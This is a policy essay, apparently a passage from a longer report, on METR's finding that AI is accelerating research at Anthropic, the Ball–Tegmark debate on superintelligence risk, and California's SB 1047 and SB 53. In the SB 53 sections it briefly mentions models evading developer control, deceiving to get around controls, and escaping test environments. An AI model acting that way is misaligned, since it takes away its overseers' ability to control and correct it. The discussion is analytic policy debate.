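The best evidence so far comes from a small METR team that spent 11 weeks studying Anthropic between August and October 2026 and interviewed about 15 of its employees. METR took no payment, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). The team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, but would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times as fast.

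They relied partly on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores on many benchmarks. Since October 2025, Anthropic's scores had been rising 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. When the team included models from all developers, the figure fell to 1.4. METR guessed that AI itself caused about 80% of the current acceleration.

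Outsiders cannot check much of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic had also been cautious in public. Its August risk report put the speed-up at less than a factor of two, but METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators in the private version, according to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026). At the start of November, Anthropic said in its S-1 securities filing that it might soon meet its own threshold for dramatic acceleration. On November 10, it said in an amended filing that it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models rather than on what it had observed.

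A doubling may sound modest, but Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the assessment, argues that it implies much more. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026), Cotra works backwards from overall progress to the speed of the researchers:

1. Progress comes from better methods and from more computing power for training. Suppose each had contributed one unit a year. To double the total from two to four while computing power still contributes one, methods must contribute three.
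2. Better methods come from research labour and from computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally and only labour increases, progress in methods rises with the square root of labour. Tripling it therefore takes nine times the labour.
3. Faster research uses up the easy ideas sooner, so labour has to keep growing just to hold the new pace.

Under a range of assumptions, Cotra estimates an acceleration of four to nine times for the first two steps, and perhaps ten for all three. Anthropic's staff informally reported about 12. If this acceleration keeps compounding, she writes, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year.

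Karthik Tadepalli thinks this gives AI too much credit. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the acceleration, but a lab also uses compute to run experiments, and it has good reason to buy more when its researchers speed up. *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* (Tadepalli, 2026) models progress in methods as proportional to labour^0.55 × compute^0.45. In this model, tripling progress through labour alone would take about 7.4 times the labour, but three times would be enough if the lab also tripled its compute for experiments. Once Tadepalli accounts for growth in experimental compute, AI's share of the acceleration falls below half.

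*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. This counts against part of what Ball expected, which was that computing power and diminishing returns would be bottlenecks. Neither has stopped the acceleration so far. But if Tadepalli is right, chips matter about as much as Ball thought, and the loop can run only as fast as a lab can get more of them. METR's finding also does not address Ball's main argument, which is about what a superintelligence could do once it existed. METR separates the pace of research from immediate danger, and its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low.

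Safety advocates have changed their views more, though mostly towards what they already believed. Cotra calls the assessment the most important news about AI risk in a couple of years. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, made only minor changes to his forecasts because he had expected something like it. He notes that Greenblatt had predicted a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year. The matter may also become harder to settle by measurement. Two weeks after the assessment, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, warned that the abilities that matter for AI research were getting harder to measure.

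### Whether a mistake could be undone

Ball would mostly regulate AI as Americans have regulated other technologies. People use a new product, some get hurt, courts decide who pays, and standards develop from that experience. Tegmark thinks this worked well for fire and cars and would still work for most AI. But he argues that some technologies are so powerful that even one mistake is too many. For example, we don't wait for a private owner to set off a hydrogen bomb before deciding whether to allow private ownership. He puts superintelligence in the same class or a worse one, because it could kill everyone, while some people would survive a nuclear war.

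Ball readily granted part of this. If somebody used an OpenAI model to start a pandemic that caused $100 trillion of damage, he said, a lawsuit would bankrupt the company and still leave most victims without compensation. He agreed that extreme risks are a classic case for public policy beyond liability. But he did not consider a takeover a foreseeable risk, because he had seen no persuasive account of how it would happen. He also thinks forecasters tend to imagine that society won't adapt to AI. Five years earlier, he said, anyone shown the AI tools of 2025 would have predicted the end of elections and of software engineering as a job.

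Alon answers that muddling through works only while people can still correct their errors. A sufficiently capable system might stop them from doing so, and they might not know beforehand which system will be the first that can. Ball rejects the idea that developers must get alignment right on the first try, because he thinks even a misaligned superintelligence would be too weak to win. The two sides therefore mostly disagree here about how powerful such a system would be. If Ball is wrong about that, he gives little other reason to think the errors could be reversed.

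### Misuse

Ball takes the danger of people using AI to kill other people far more seriously than the risk he puts at 0.01%. In the 80,000 Hours interview, he mocked the idea that liability would deal with a pandemic started by a terrorist, saying he looked forward to suing al-Qaeda. He thinks AI companies are responsible for mitigating well-known dangers of this kind. He told Tegmark that researchers could already use models trained on genetic sequences to simulate how viruses become more virulent, though the work was at an early stage.

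Ball would rather put the safeguards in the physical world than in the model. A terrorist who designs a virus on a computer still has to make it, so the companies that sell synthetic DNA can screen orders for dangerous sequences, and governments can restrict the laboratories that handle the worst pathogens. He worked on some of these policies in the White House. Tegmark asked why a biologist needs approval for experiments that make a virus more dangerous, while an AI lab needs none for research that makes AI improve itself.

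The essay *ASI existential risk* warns that many people mistakenly dismiss existential risk altogether because they find a rogue superintelligence implausible. An obedient AI could still help somebody build a terrible weapon. Ball mostly avoids this mistake, but his estimate of the risk of a takeover can't serve as his estimate of the risk of catastrophe, because it leaves out this kind of misuse.

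### When slowing down is worth it

A simple inequality shows how much the probability matters. Slowing AI down pays if

p × e × L > C

where p is the chance of catastrophe, e is the share of that chance that slowing removes, L is the loss if the catastrophe happens, and C is the cost of delay. The values that follow are illustrative, and nobody in the debate proposed them. With L = 100, C = 2 and e = 0.5, the break-even value of p is 2 ÷ (0.5 × 100), or 4%.

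Tegmark's 90% is far above this threshold, and Ball's 0.01% is far below it. With Ball's figure, slowing down would have an expected benefit of 0.005 and do harm of 2. The comparison is rough because the two figures describe different events and Ball's leaves out misuse. A safety advocate could also object that human extinction is much more than 50 times as bad as delay. If it were 20,000 times as bad, even 0.01% would meet the threshold. Ball could reply that delay also harms people, such as those who die waiting for a cure that AI would have found.

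The break-even probability depends just as much on whether the policy works:

| Share of the risk that slowing removes (e) | Chance of catastrophe needed to justify it (p) |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | More than 4% |
| 0.25 | More than 8% |
| 0.1 | More than 20% |
| 0.05 | More than 40% |
| 0.02 or less | No value is high enough |

If regulation makes safety worse, e is below zero and the left side of the inequality is negative. No value of p can then justify the policy, and a higher p strengthens the case against it. Ball told Tegmark it was very possible that regulation would make safety worse. He argued that researchers have to build at least large parts of a powerful system to find out whether it is safe, so a ban would leave that work to one specially approved group. The result might be a monopoly or a global cartel of governments, which could itself be dangerous.

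This may be a stronger argument for Ball than his 0.01% estimate, because it would still hold if the risk turned out to be large. But he cannot apply it to every ban, because he has written that he would support one if he thought AI could master molecular engineering overnight. That position makes sense only if he thinks a ban would reduce the danger in that case.

Preparing to slow down also requires giving up much less than slowing down does, so a person could accept it at a much lower p. This may help explain how Ball could sign the pacing letter of July 2026 while still opposing a ban.

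### The superintelligence statement and the ban bill

The Ball and Tegmark debate grew out of a statement the Future of Life Institute published in October 2025. The statement called for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely and controllably, and until the public strongly supports it. Its supporters had very different reasons. Tegmark said that Mike Mullen, a former chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, saw loss of control as a threat to national security. Bannon feared that American workers would end up living on handouts, and religious leaders thought superintelligence would harm human dignity.

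Ball saw this variety as a warning. He said he would not worry much if the Supreme Court had to vote on whether each new model was likely to take over the world, because a useful GPT-7 would pass easily. But he thought that if a panel of unions and other interest groups had to decide whether GPT-7 was good for the economy, it might block the model to protect jobs. Tegmark agreed that this could happen.

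Ball and Tegmark disagreed about whether anyone could write a law banning superintelligence. Ball said a statute would have to define superintelligence, and that any plausible definition would also cover systems people want, such as one that solves mathematics. He predicted that, in practice, lawmakers would allow the next model and ban the one after it. Tegmark replied that the statement was vague on purpose. He said the public had agreed that child pornography should be illegal before lawyers worked out exactly what counted, and he hoped public agreement would come first here too. His law would not define superintelligence. It would require companies to show that their systems would not cause certain harms, such as overthrowing the government, much as drug companies must show that a medicine is safe. Ball pointed out that this was a licensing system rather than a ban, and that Tegmark had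 spent little time defending the ban.

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in September 2026. The bill, which Congress has not passed, would ban superintelligence by name, along with systems that have certain "precursor" traits, and would pause advanced AI development. Reason reported on it in November under the headline "Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI...", which is close to what Ball had predicted a year earlier. Some opponents of a ban still support rules. Townhall's *It Wouldn't Be Intelligent to Ban AI Superintelligence* (2026), a column on a conservative site, recommends focusing on regulation and security instead.

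Casar has since called a narrower ban on recursive self-improvement a priority for the next Congress. The ban would target the process that worries Tegmark most, but METR's work at Anthropic shows how hard it would be to define what is banned. AI already speeds up research there, and there is no obvious point at which ordinary software tools become self-improvement. Lorica also asks what should count as self-improvement. Tadepalli's argument favours limiting the computing power that labs use for research, which an inspector could at least measure. The inspector would still need to know how a lab was using its chips, because the same chips can run experiments or answer customers' questions.

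## Whether to write rules early or wait

Lawmakers cannot yet define recursive self-improvement well enough to ban it, but by the time the definition is obvious, the process may be well under way. This is a case of the Collingridge dilemma, which David Collingridge described in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). A new technology is easy to steer, but nobody knows yet what it will do. Once its effects are clear, businesses and habits have grown up around it, and changing course is hard and expensive.

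Safety advocates worry most about acting too late, while Ball worries that rules, like technologies, become hard to change. Path dependence is the tendency of an early rule or institution to persist and shape what follows after the reasons for it have lapsed. If path dependence is strong, lawmakers can't safely treat an early law as an experiment, because it will stay in force even if it fails. The California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee faced the choice between acting early and waiting in July 2025, when its analysis of a bill called SB 53 quoted the International AI Safety Report on the risks of each.

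### Ball's case for waiting

Ball told 80,000 Hours that he entered AI policy to defend open-source AI because he feared that a few companies would become too powerful. If many people can build and run capable models, a company like OpenAI is less likely to become worth $50 trillion and dominate everyone else. But he also said open source might turn out to be terrible, and he did not know whether AI companies would resemble utilities or Standard Oil. Legislators who write a law now have to assume an answer, and if they restrict open models to prevent misuse, they might remove the best protection against monopoly.

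Ball used the Food and Drug Administration to show Tegmark how such assumptions persist. The agency's trials test a drug on a large population and look for an average effect, which makes sense if a disease works the same way in everyone. Scientists have since learned that cancer can differ greatly from person to person, so the best treatment may be tailored to one patient, and a large trial can't test that. Ball said the old assumption survives partly because the people who run expensive trials depend on it. When Tegmark asked whether Americans would be better off without the agency, Ball called for deep reform instead of closure. His example shows that early rules can become outdated, but not that having no rules would have been better.

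Ball also thinks democratic government is meant to respond to the public's impulses, and his months in the White House convinced him that it is very hard for Washington to do anything else. He expects AGI to change how government itself works, so he sees little point in extending ageing institutions to cover it before anyone knows what might replace them.

His last reason is that he isn't sure enough of his forecasts. He will bet on them in financial markets, but being 60% or 70% sure of a vision of the future is not enough for him to recommend policies that affect many people. He said that even if he were emperor of the world, he would hold back from measures he suspects might be necessary, because he distrusts his own intuitions.

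This standard is hard to apply evenly. Leaving AI alone also affects many people, and people routinely insure against events much less likely than 60%. Ball's better point is that a law depends on the details of a forecast. Someone could be right that AI will be dangerous and still write a rule for the wrong kind of system.

### Quantum computers and continual learning

Ball does support acting early against some threats, and his example is quantum computing. Mathematicians have shown that a large enough quantum computer could break the encryption that protects much of the world's communications. Nobody has built one, but the threat and the remedy are both well defined. The remedy is to develop new encryption algorithms, set standards for them and install them. Apple's iMessage already uses quantum-resistant encryption. Ball thinks parts of biosecurity and cybersecurity are similar, though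 less clearly defined.

Ball uses continual learning as an example of why lawmakers should wait. Current models learn mostly in training, so a model would struggle to work out the controls of an unfamiliar digger by trial and error, which a person could do. Labs might overcome this by giving the model an enormous context window, the text it can take in at once, so that it can consult a very long record of what it has seen. Ball thinks the rules for such a system would not be very different from today's. Labs might instead let the model rewrite its own parameters as it works. That system could change after its developer had tested it, and Ball thinks it would pose a whole different set of risks. He doesn't want lawmakers to assume either approach when they write a law.

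Some measures would help in both cases. Wiblin's summary of the 80,000 Hours interview, *Dean Ball on how AI is a huge deal* (2025), lists transparency requirements and whistleblower protection among Ball's exceptions. So Ball's advice to wait applies only to rules that depend on how the technology turns out.

### Replies from Wiblin and Tegmark

Wiblin, who interviewed Ball, told him that most people in AI safety have the opposite instinct. They want to pass rules that might not be necessary for a couple of years, because a government that waits until the risk has arrived may not get its rules and institutions working in time. Passing rules early also gives legislatures practice. They could work a little more like software companies, passing something modest, seeing how it works and improving it each year. And waiting for clarity may be futile, since AI keeps changing and shows no sign of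 stabilizing.

He also compared policy advice to medicine. Patients often ask what their doctor would do in their place because they want the doctor's whole judgement, not just the part that is easy to defend. Similarly, an adviser who privately expects trouble but leaves that expectation out of his recommendations may be withholding the most useful thing he knows.

In *Max Tegmark vs. Dean Ball*, Ball said that general safety standards for AI models would develop gradually over the next decade or even longer. Tegmark asked whether that might be after superintelligence, and Ball answered, "Maybe. Yes." His answer follows from his own forecast. Ball can accept standards arriving that late because he doubts that a superintelligent system could defeat humanity, while Tegmark can't because he thinks one mistake could be final. They disagree about timing largely because they disagree about loss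 of control.

The argument for practice doesn't depend on any of this and would apply even if AI were only moderately dangerous. But it assumes that legislatures will revise the laws they pass, which Ball doubts.

### The libertarian test of demonstrated harm

Many libertarians would let government act only after a technology has hurt someone in a way existing law cannot handle. They consider rules that require advance approval wrong in principle, no matter how well the drafters understand the risk. The R Street Institute's *New California AI bill threatens to cripple U.S. innovation* criticized SB 1047, California's 2024 AI safety bill, as a system "based on requiring permission from the state at every turn".

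Ball often sounds like a strict libertarian. He wrote in 2024 that public policy "should react to known facts", and he would usually let courts deal with harm before officials write standards. But he wants government to prepare for quantum computers that can break encryption, even though none has done so yet. To support acting before harm occurs, he needs to see a specific way it would happen or evidence that a dangerous ability is close, while a strict libertarian would wait for the harm itself.

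In practice the two sides can be close. The Reason Foundation's *California's AI law works by staying narrow* is favourable to SB 53, California's 2025 disclosure law, even though nobody had shown that a frontier model had caused a catastrophe. A libertarian can presumably accept a duty to publish more easily than a duty to ask permission. The two sides would disagree over a rule that restricted a model because of what it could do, before it had caused any harm.

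### How Ball came to oppose SB 1047

State Senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047 in February 2024, and Ball attacked it in Hyperdimensional's *California's Effort to Strangle AI*. The bill's first version required developers to decide before training whether they could "reasonably exclude" the possibility that a model would have a hazardous capability, such as helping someone cause $500 million of damage through cyberattacks on infrastructure. Developers who could exclude it had to certify this under penalty of perjury. Those who could not had to follow rules that Ball thought would make open release impossible.

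Ball argued that nobody could honestly make such a promise. He told GPT-4 that it was the assistant to an IT director at a wastewater plant and asked it for an email telling all employees to reset their passwords. The model wrote a good one, and a hacker would only have needed to add a malicious link. Nothing in the request indicated a crime. Ball was less careful about the perjury clause, which he thought would make developers guilty of a felony if they turned out to be wrong. Perjury normally requires a knowing falsehood, and Transformer's *California's latest AI safety bill might stand a chance* later said it was misleading to warn that developers could go to jail for other people's misuse of their products.

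He also objected to the dangers the bill named. In an April 2024 email in Marginal Revolution's *Dean Ball on the new California AI bill* (2024), he called its references to models that commit crimes on their own and model weights that "escape" from data centers "the stuff of science fiction, codified in ...".

Wiener amended the bill that August, adopting many suggestions from Anthropic. Ball still opposed it in Hyperdimensional's *SB 1047 is Amended*, mainly because it would create a regulator open to political pressure, demanded compliance with safety standards that did not exist, and threatened open models through its liability rules. But he granted that if AI became dangerous enough, the amended bill would be "among the lightest touch ways of mitigating foreseeable harms". He did not think AI was that dangerous yet, and he promised to change his mind if the evidence changed.

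The legislature passed SB 1047 at the end of August. OpenAI released o1-preview, a model trained to reason at length before answering, on September 12. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on September 29. He objected that it ignored whether a system was used in high-risk settings, according to *AI Safety Newsletter #42* from the Center for AI Safety, whose sister organisation co-sponsored the bill.

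### How SB 53 differed

Newsom then commissioned a report from an expert group whose leaders included the computer scientist Fei-Fei Li, an opponent of SB 1047. Tran (2025), in *Governing Frontier AI*, follows the path from the veto through this group to SB 53, Wiener's 2025 bill. Transformer reports that lawmakers narrowed the new bill by dropping independent audits, which would not have started until 2030, and raising the revenue at which a company counts as large from $100 million to $500 million. Late changes also cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, according to a bill analysis by the California Legislature. Newsom signed SB 53 on September 29, 2025, exactly a year after the veto.

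Comparing the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) as passed with its *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) as signed shows how much had changed.

| | SB 1047 | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Models covered | More than 10^26 training operations and $100 million in computing cost, plus some fine-tuned versions | More than 10^26 operations, including later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning |
| Companies covered | Any developer of such a model | The same, but the heaviest duties apply only above $500 million in annual revenue |
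| Before training | Safety protocol, cybersecurity and the ability to shut everything down | No separate duties |
| Before release | No release if the risk of critical harm is unreasonable | Publication of a transparency report |
| Safety plan | Must meet a legal duty of reasonable care | Developer writes its own, publishes it and must follow it |
| Outside audits | Every year from 2026 | None required |
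| New regulator | Board of Frontier Models | None; the state's emergency office receives reports |
| Harm in view | Mass casualties, or $500 million of damage in some cases | More than 50 people dead or seriously injured, or over $1 billion of damage |

Stanford Law School's *California’s Disclosure Gambit* (2026) stresses that SB 53 sets no testing standard and does not stop a company from releasing a model that fails the company's own tests. SB 1047 would have blocked such a release if the risk was unreasonable. A company could comply with SB 53 by publishing a weak plan and following it.

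### What changed Ball's mind

In an interview with Wiblin recorded five days before Newsom signed SB 53, Ball said o1-preview was a large part of why he supported the bill. After using the model a little, he could see that superhuman mathematics, and perhaps superhuman coding, were well within sight. He also said that he and the people behind SB 1047 had come to understand each other better, partly for reasons unrelated to AI progress.

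*An Extraordinary Alien*, which Ball published in Hyperdimensional the week after o1-preview came out, complicates this. The new model made him more confident that AI able to automate scientific research would arrive by the end of the decade, and he noted that OpenAI now rated its models' bioweapons risk as "moderate". But at first it also strengthened his objection to bills like SB 1047. The o1 models had improved by thinking for longer, and one of them seemed quite small, so a dangerous model might fall below any computing threshold that a law could sensibly set. He wrote that it was possible "pre-emptive model-based regulation might not work at all".

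The change in the text could almost fully explain his support. SB 53 creates no new regulator, lets companies write their own safety plans and omits the liability provisions, so it meets all three of his objections from August 2024. It keeps the computing threshold, which he still dislikes. On a Lawfare podcast soon after the veto, he called transparency about safety plans a good idea. A year later he still told 80,000 Hours that a government body overseeing the labs would be very dangerous, which suggests that o1-preview had not persuaded him to support SB 1047.

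His new forecast probably also persuaded him that the subject was worth a law. SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk includes a model "evading the control of its frontier developer or user" and models that carry out cyberattacks or thefts without meaningful human oversight. These are close to the scenarios he had called science fiction. By 2025 he could support a law that covered them, provided it only required companies to assess and report such risks.

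The computing threshold is also the best evidence for his theory of path dependence. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI used a threshold of 10^26 operations to decide which companies had to report to the government, and SB 1047 used the same number. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, months after o1-preview had exposed the threshold's weakness, yet SB 53 kept the threshold. According to the Reason Foundation, New York's AI safety bill used it too, alongside tests based on cost. SB 53 made one improvement by counting the computation used for reinforcement learning, the method behind o1, but it still doesn't count the computation a model uses to produce an answer.

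### SB 53 in force

Since SB 53 took effect on January 1, 2026, large developers have had to publish and follow a framework for assessing and reducing catastrophic risk. They must also publish a summary of their risk assessments with each new frontier model, and send the state summaries, by default every three months, of the risks from models they use internally. Developers have 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law* puts the penalty at up to $1 million per violation. That is little money to a company with $500 million in revenue, so much of the pressure to comply probably comes from publicity and from employees, whom the law protects if they report serious dangers.

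Before the law passed, Transformer pointed out that most of the companies already published something similar. The main change is that a false statement or a broken promise can now be illegal. The law's most visible effect so far has been to prompt similar legislation in other states. The New Republic's *Risk Assessment* reports that New York has copied it and that similar bills are moving through the legislatures of Michigan, Massachusetts and Illinois, while Republicans in Congress try to override such laws.

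It is much harder to tell whether SB 53 has made anyone safer. California's public records law exempts incident reports and internal risk summaries, and the state does not have to publish its first anonymised account of incidents until January 2027. Companies may also redact trade secrets from what they publish. The public therefore can't yet judge whether the state is learning anything it would otherwise have missed.

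The definition of an incident is narrow, too. Loss of control counts only if it causes death or injury. Deception counts if a model uses it to get around its developer's controls, outside a test designed to provoke it, in a way that clearly increases catastrophic risk. A model that broke out of a test environment by exploiting a software flaw, but deceived and hurt nobody, would probably not qualify. Yet escapes like this became one of the main warning signs of 2026. Ball could say that the gap results from lawmakers trying to define dangers early. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) argues that transparency alone is not enough, and advocates who share that view could say that lawmakers asked for too little.

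### How much warning a law needs

Ball's approach amounts to acting at the last responsible moment, when officials know as much as possible but can still prevent the harm. It works only if

W ≥ P + S

where W is the time between a harm becoming foreseeable and the harm itself, P is the time a law takes to pass, and S is the time before it starts.

For SB 53, P + S was 359 days, from its introduction on January 7, 2025 (FastDemocracy, *Artificial intelligence models*, 2025) until it took effect. This was quick because much of the work had already gone into SB 1047 and the expert report. Counting from the introduction of SB 1047, California took almost 23 months to get a law that mostly requires disclosure. Congress, which has yet to pass any frontier AI law, would probably take longer.

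The table compares these periods with Greenblatt's two doubling times for the length of task that AI can handle, one at the historical rate and one at the faster rate of 2025.

| Period | Days | Growth in task length, doubling every 210 days | Growth in task length, doubling every 135 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Introduction of SB 53 to its start | 359 | 3.3 times | 6.3 times |
| Release of o1-preview to the start of SB 53 | 476 | 4.8 times | 11.5 times |
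| Introduction of SB 1047 to the start of SB 53 | 694 | 9.9 times | 35 times |

If AI could do one-hour tasks when a legislature started work on a law, then at the 2025 rate it could do six-hour tasks by the time the law took effect. METR later found that the pace had doubled at Anthropic. If that halved the doubling time, AI could do 40-hour tasks by then, though this conversion is rough because METR used a different measure. These figures show how far AI can move beyond the systems lawmakers had in mind, although a system that can do longer tasks is not necessarily more dangerous.

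AI capabilities also spread faster than legislatures pass bills. In September 2024, Ball predicted that a Chinese company would match OpenAI's o1 within a few months. The Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model that anyone could download, in January 2025, the same month Wiener introduced SB 53.

Quantum code-breaking passes the test easily because W is so long. The US standards agency asked for new encryption algorithms in 2016 and published its first finished standards in 2024. The work took eight years even though the problem was well defined and there was broad agreement, and it succeeded because nobody waited for a machine that could break the existing encryption.

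Continual learning is a harder case for Ball. A lab could discover how to make a model rewrite its own parameters, use the method internally for months and then announce it with a product. Outsiders would then know which kind of rule they needed, but W might be close to zero for any harm that began inside the lab or soon after release. Waiting is much safer for harms that depend on adoption. If Ball is right that hospitals, armies and factories change slowly, legislators will have years to watch AI affect jobs or concentrate wealth before they must respond. However, the groups that profit from these changes will also have had years to organise.

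Governments can improve the odds without guessing what AI will become. Disclosure can lengthen W, since a state that receives regular reports on what labs use internally may learn of a danger before the public does. Preparation can shorten P + S. The pacing letter that Ball signed in July 2026 called for methods of slowing AI to be ready before anyone decides to use them.

A law can also set up a process for updating it. SB 1047 would have had a state agency revise the definition of a covered model every year from 2027, subject to the new board's approval. Under SB 53, the Department of Technology can only recommend changes. This gives officials less power, as Ball would want, but the legislature has to pass every correction.

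## Whether government agencies can regulate frontier AI

Rules could keep up with AI more easily if an expert agency could revise them without going back to the legislature. Ball and the libertarian skeptics distrust agencies with this power. They think officials would know too little about the technology, that interest groups would push an AI regulator well beyond its original purpose, and that a general-purpose model has no single safety property to certify. These arguments got an unexpected test in the summer of 2026, when the Trump administration began to decide which frontier models the public could use.

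### What officials would know

In *Max Tegmark vs. Dean Ball*, Ball said that officials who write technical standards in a conference room, before anyone has practical experience to draw on, tend to produce unrealistic and burdensome rules. He said the Trump administration had renamed the government's AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) partly to show that its ultimate job was to develop technical standards.

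An agency also needs enough staff to keep up with model releases. Frazier and Rozenshtein (2026), in *AI Governance by Phone Call*, cite Chilson's observation that companies had recently released six models in three months. At that rate, an agency that took 90 days to review each model would have about six under review at once, and one that took 30 days would have about two. Frazier and Rozenshtein favour early government access to models, but they call it an open question whether CAISI could handle 90-day reviews.

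But officials can learn about frontier models by testing them. CAISI does this before release under agreements with the labs, and Britain's AI Security Institute does similar work. The labs hold most of the relevant information, so officials who put off testing until they understand the models may never understand them. Ball's argument is therefore a good reason to start with testing and set binding standards later, but a weaker reason to have no agency at all.

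Politicians can also waste an agency's expertise. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* relays a Wall Street Journal report that administration officials had told CAISI to temporarily stop publishing its reviews of AI models. Outside researchers can't correct mistakes in the reviews while they are unpublished.

### How a regulator's remit could widen

Ball set out the political argument in *The Political Economy of AI Regulation*, which he published in Hyperdimensional in 2024 while California was considering SB 1047. He uses public choice theory, which treats officials as people with careers and budgets to protect. He assumes that within ten or 20 years AI will threaten the economic interests of politically powerful groups such as doctors, lawyers and teachers, and that regulators respond to pressure from those groups or from politicians who are responding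 to them.

He asks readers to imagine working at the Frontier Model Division, the agency that the bill would then have created to guard against catastrophe. If terrorists were using AI to attack water plants, the FBI would step in and the division might have little to do. If no such attacks happened, it would have even less to do, since its formal job was mostly receiving and filing safety paperwork, but as a new agency it would still have to prove its value.

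Now suppose that many parents start teaching their children at home with AI, and public schools begin to close. Ball expects large general models to beat specialised ones, so the model teaching those children is probably one that the division already oversees. He thinks events could then unfold like this:

1. Legislators and teachers' unions ask the division whether the models are biased or follow the state curriculum. It has no legal power over these questions, but it is the state's expert on frontier models, and its budget may be at risk.
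2. Officials reread the developer's safety certificate. Experts disagree about best practice, so they can easily find something in it to doubt.
3. The division or the attorney general sends a stern letter, demands internal records or sues.
4. Legislators reward the division with more staff and wider powers in the next session.

The version of the bill that Ball discussed also let the division lower the computing threshold for fine-tuned models, which are existing models trained further for a particular purpose. He saw nothing to stop the division from lowering it enough to cover almost any model useful in education or law.

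Each step is plausible, though the whole sequence is less likely than any single step. If each of the four steps had a 70% chance, a given interest group would have about a 24% chance of success. But AI will upset many groups, and if ten tried independently, the chance that at least one succeeded would be about 94%. These numbers are illustrative, but they show why Ball can be confident about the general outcome without knowing which group will bring it about.

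A reader who commented on the essay shared Ball's fears but drew the opposite conclusion, that a minimal rule now might prevent a much worse one later. The reader argued that some AI scandal will happen whether or not an agency exists, and that politicians will respond to it. If they have no agency to rely on, they may pass a new law in a panic, and it will probably be broader and just as exposed to interest groups.

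The James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank in Florida, cites China as a real case of a light rule growing. China began by asking companies to register their AI products and ended up with a licensing system, in which the government decides which products people can use and what those products may say. This is weak evidence about the United States, because the Chinese Communist Party controlled publishing long before it regulated chatbots. The institute also makes a point about bargaining power that applies more widely, which is that officials can demand concessions that have little to do with safety if a company cannot earn anything from a model until they approve it.

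### Therapy chatbots in Nevada and Illinois

Ball's American examples of occupational protection are two 2025 laws that restrict AI in mental health care. Nevada bars companies from presenting a chatbot as capable of providing professional mental health care. Illinois bars AI from making therapeutic decisions but lets licensed therapists use it for administrative work.

The Illinois law fits his theory, since it reserves the work for licence holders and lets them use AI to do it more cheaply. But legislators also had a safety reason, because people in distress may follow bad advice. Ball himself told Tegmark that AI companies were facing lawsuits over physical harm from chatbots and would probably lose some of them. It isn't possible to tell from the law's text which motive mattered more.

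Both legislatures did this without needing an AI regulator, and they restricted one use of AI rather than the underlying models. In his essay, Ball prefers rules on AI use to rules on models, so these laws take roughly the form he recommends, even if he dislikes their content.

The two laws support Ball's assumption that AI will come into conflict with organised professions, but they do not show that an agency makes the problem worse. If therapists can win protection without an agency, refusing to create one does little to defend the public. Ball could reply that a regulator of AI models would do more damage. Someone in Illinois who cannot get therapy from a chatbot can still use the same model to learn algebra, but a regulator that blocked the model would prevent both uses.

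### The comparison with the Food and Drug Administration

Tegmark wants an "FDA for AI", modeled on the agency that approves drugs, to run the licensing system he proposed to Ball. A drug company runs trials to measure a drug's benefits and side effects, then submits the results to experts with no financial stake, who decide whether the drug does more good than harm. Officials don't choose the ingredients. For AI, Tegmark said he would be very happy to start with one light requirement, a good quantitative case that the model would not overthrow the US government.

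Others had proposed licensing before him. *Frontier AI Regulation*, a paper by Markus Anderljung and colleagues, suggests requiring a licence to deploy a frontier model widely and possibly to develop one. The paper points out that governments already license air travel, power generation, drug manufacturing and banking. The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the technology industry, quotes the proposal.

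Tegmark's main example was thalidomide, but he got its history wrong, and the real history supports his case better. He said the drug had left more than 100,000 American babies without arms or legs. Most of its victims, probably somewhat more than 10,000 children, were born outside the United States, because the FDA kept it off the American market. Frances Kelsey, an FDA reviewer, repeatedly asked the manufacturer for better safety data, though she had no rule about birth defects and did not know the drug caused them. An approval process can therefore prevent a harm nobody has predicted, as long as the company has to prove its product is safe.

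Tegmark also thinks requiring approval would change how companies spend money. He guessed that leading AI labs devote about 1% of their spending to safety, much less than drug companies spend on clinical trials and safety. A drug company that gets approval first can earn a fortune, so its safety researchers help it compete. He suggested that colleagues in an AI lab may see safety researchers as slowing everyone down.

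Ball first answered that regulators rarely ask anyone to prove a negative. The Federal Aviation Administration checks many smaller claims, such as whether the metal in a turbine blade meets a technical standard, instead of making a manufacturer prove that a plane will never crash. It may also look at how the blade's maker manages risk. Nobody has comparable standards for the parts of an AI model.

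Tegmark replied that governments can set an overall target and let companies decide how to meet it. He said, for example, that a company that wants to build a nuclear reactor must calculate that the risk of a meltdown is less than one every 10,000 years. Ball agreed in principle, but said that in practice official guidelines push engineers towards some designs and away from others.

Ball's estimate of the chance of an AI takeover is 0.01%, the same as the reactor limit of one in 10,000. The two figures are not quite comparable, since the reactor limit applies to each year and Ball's estimate to the whole future. But an AI takeover would be far worse than a meltdown, so a regulator that treated AI like nuclear power would presumably demand a lower risk than the one Ball already accepts.

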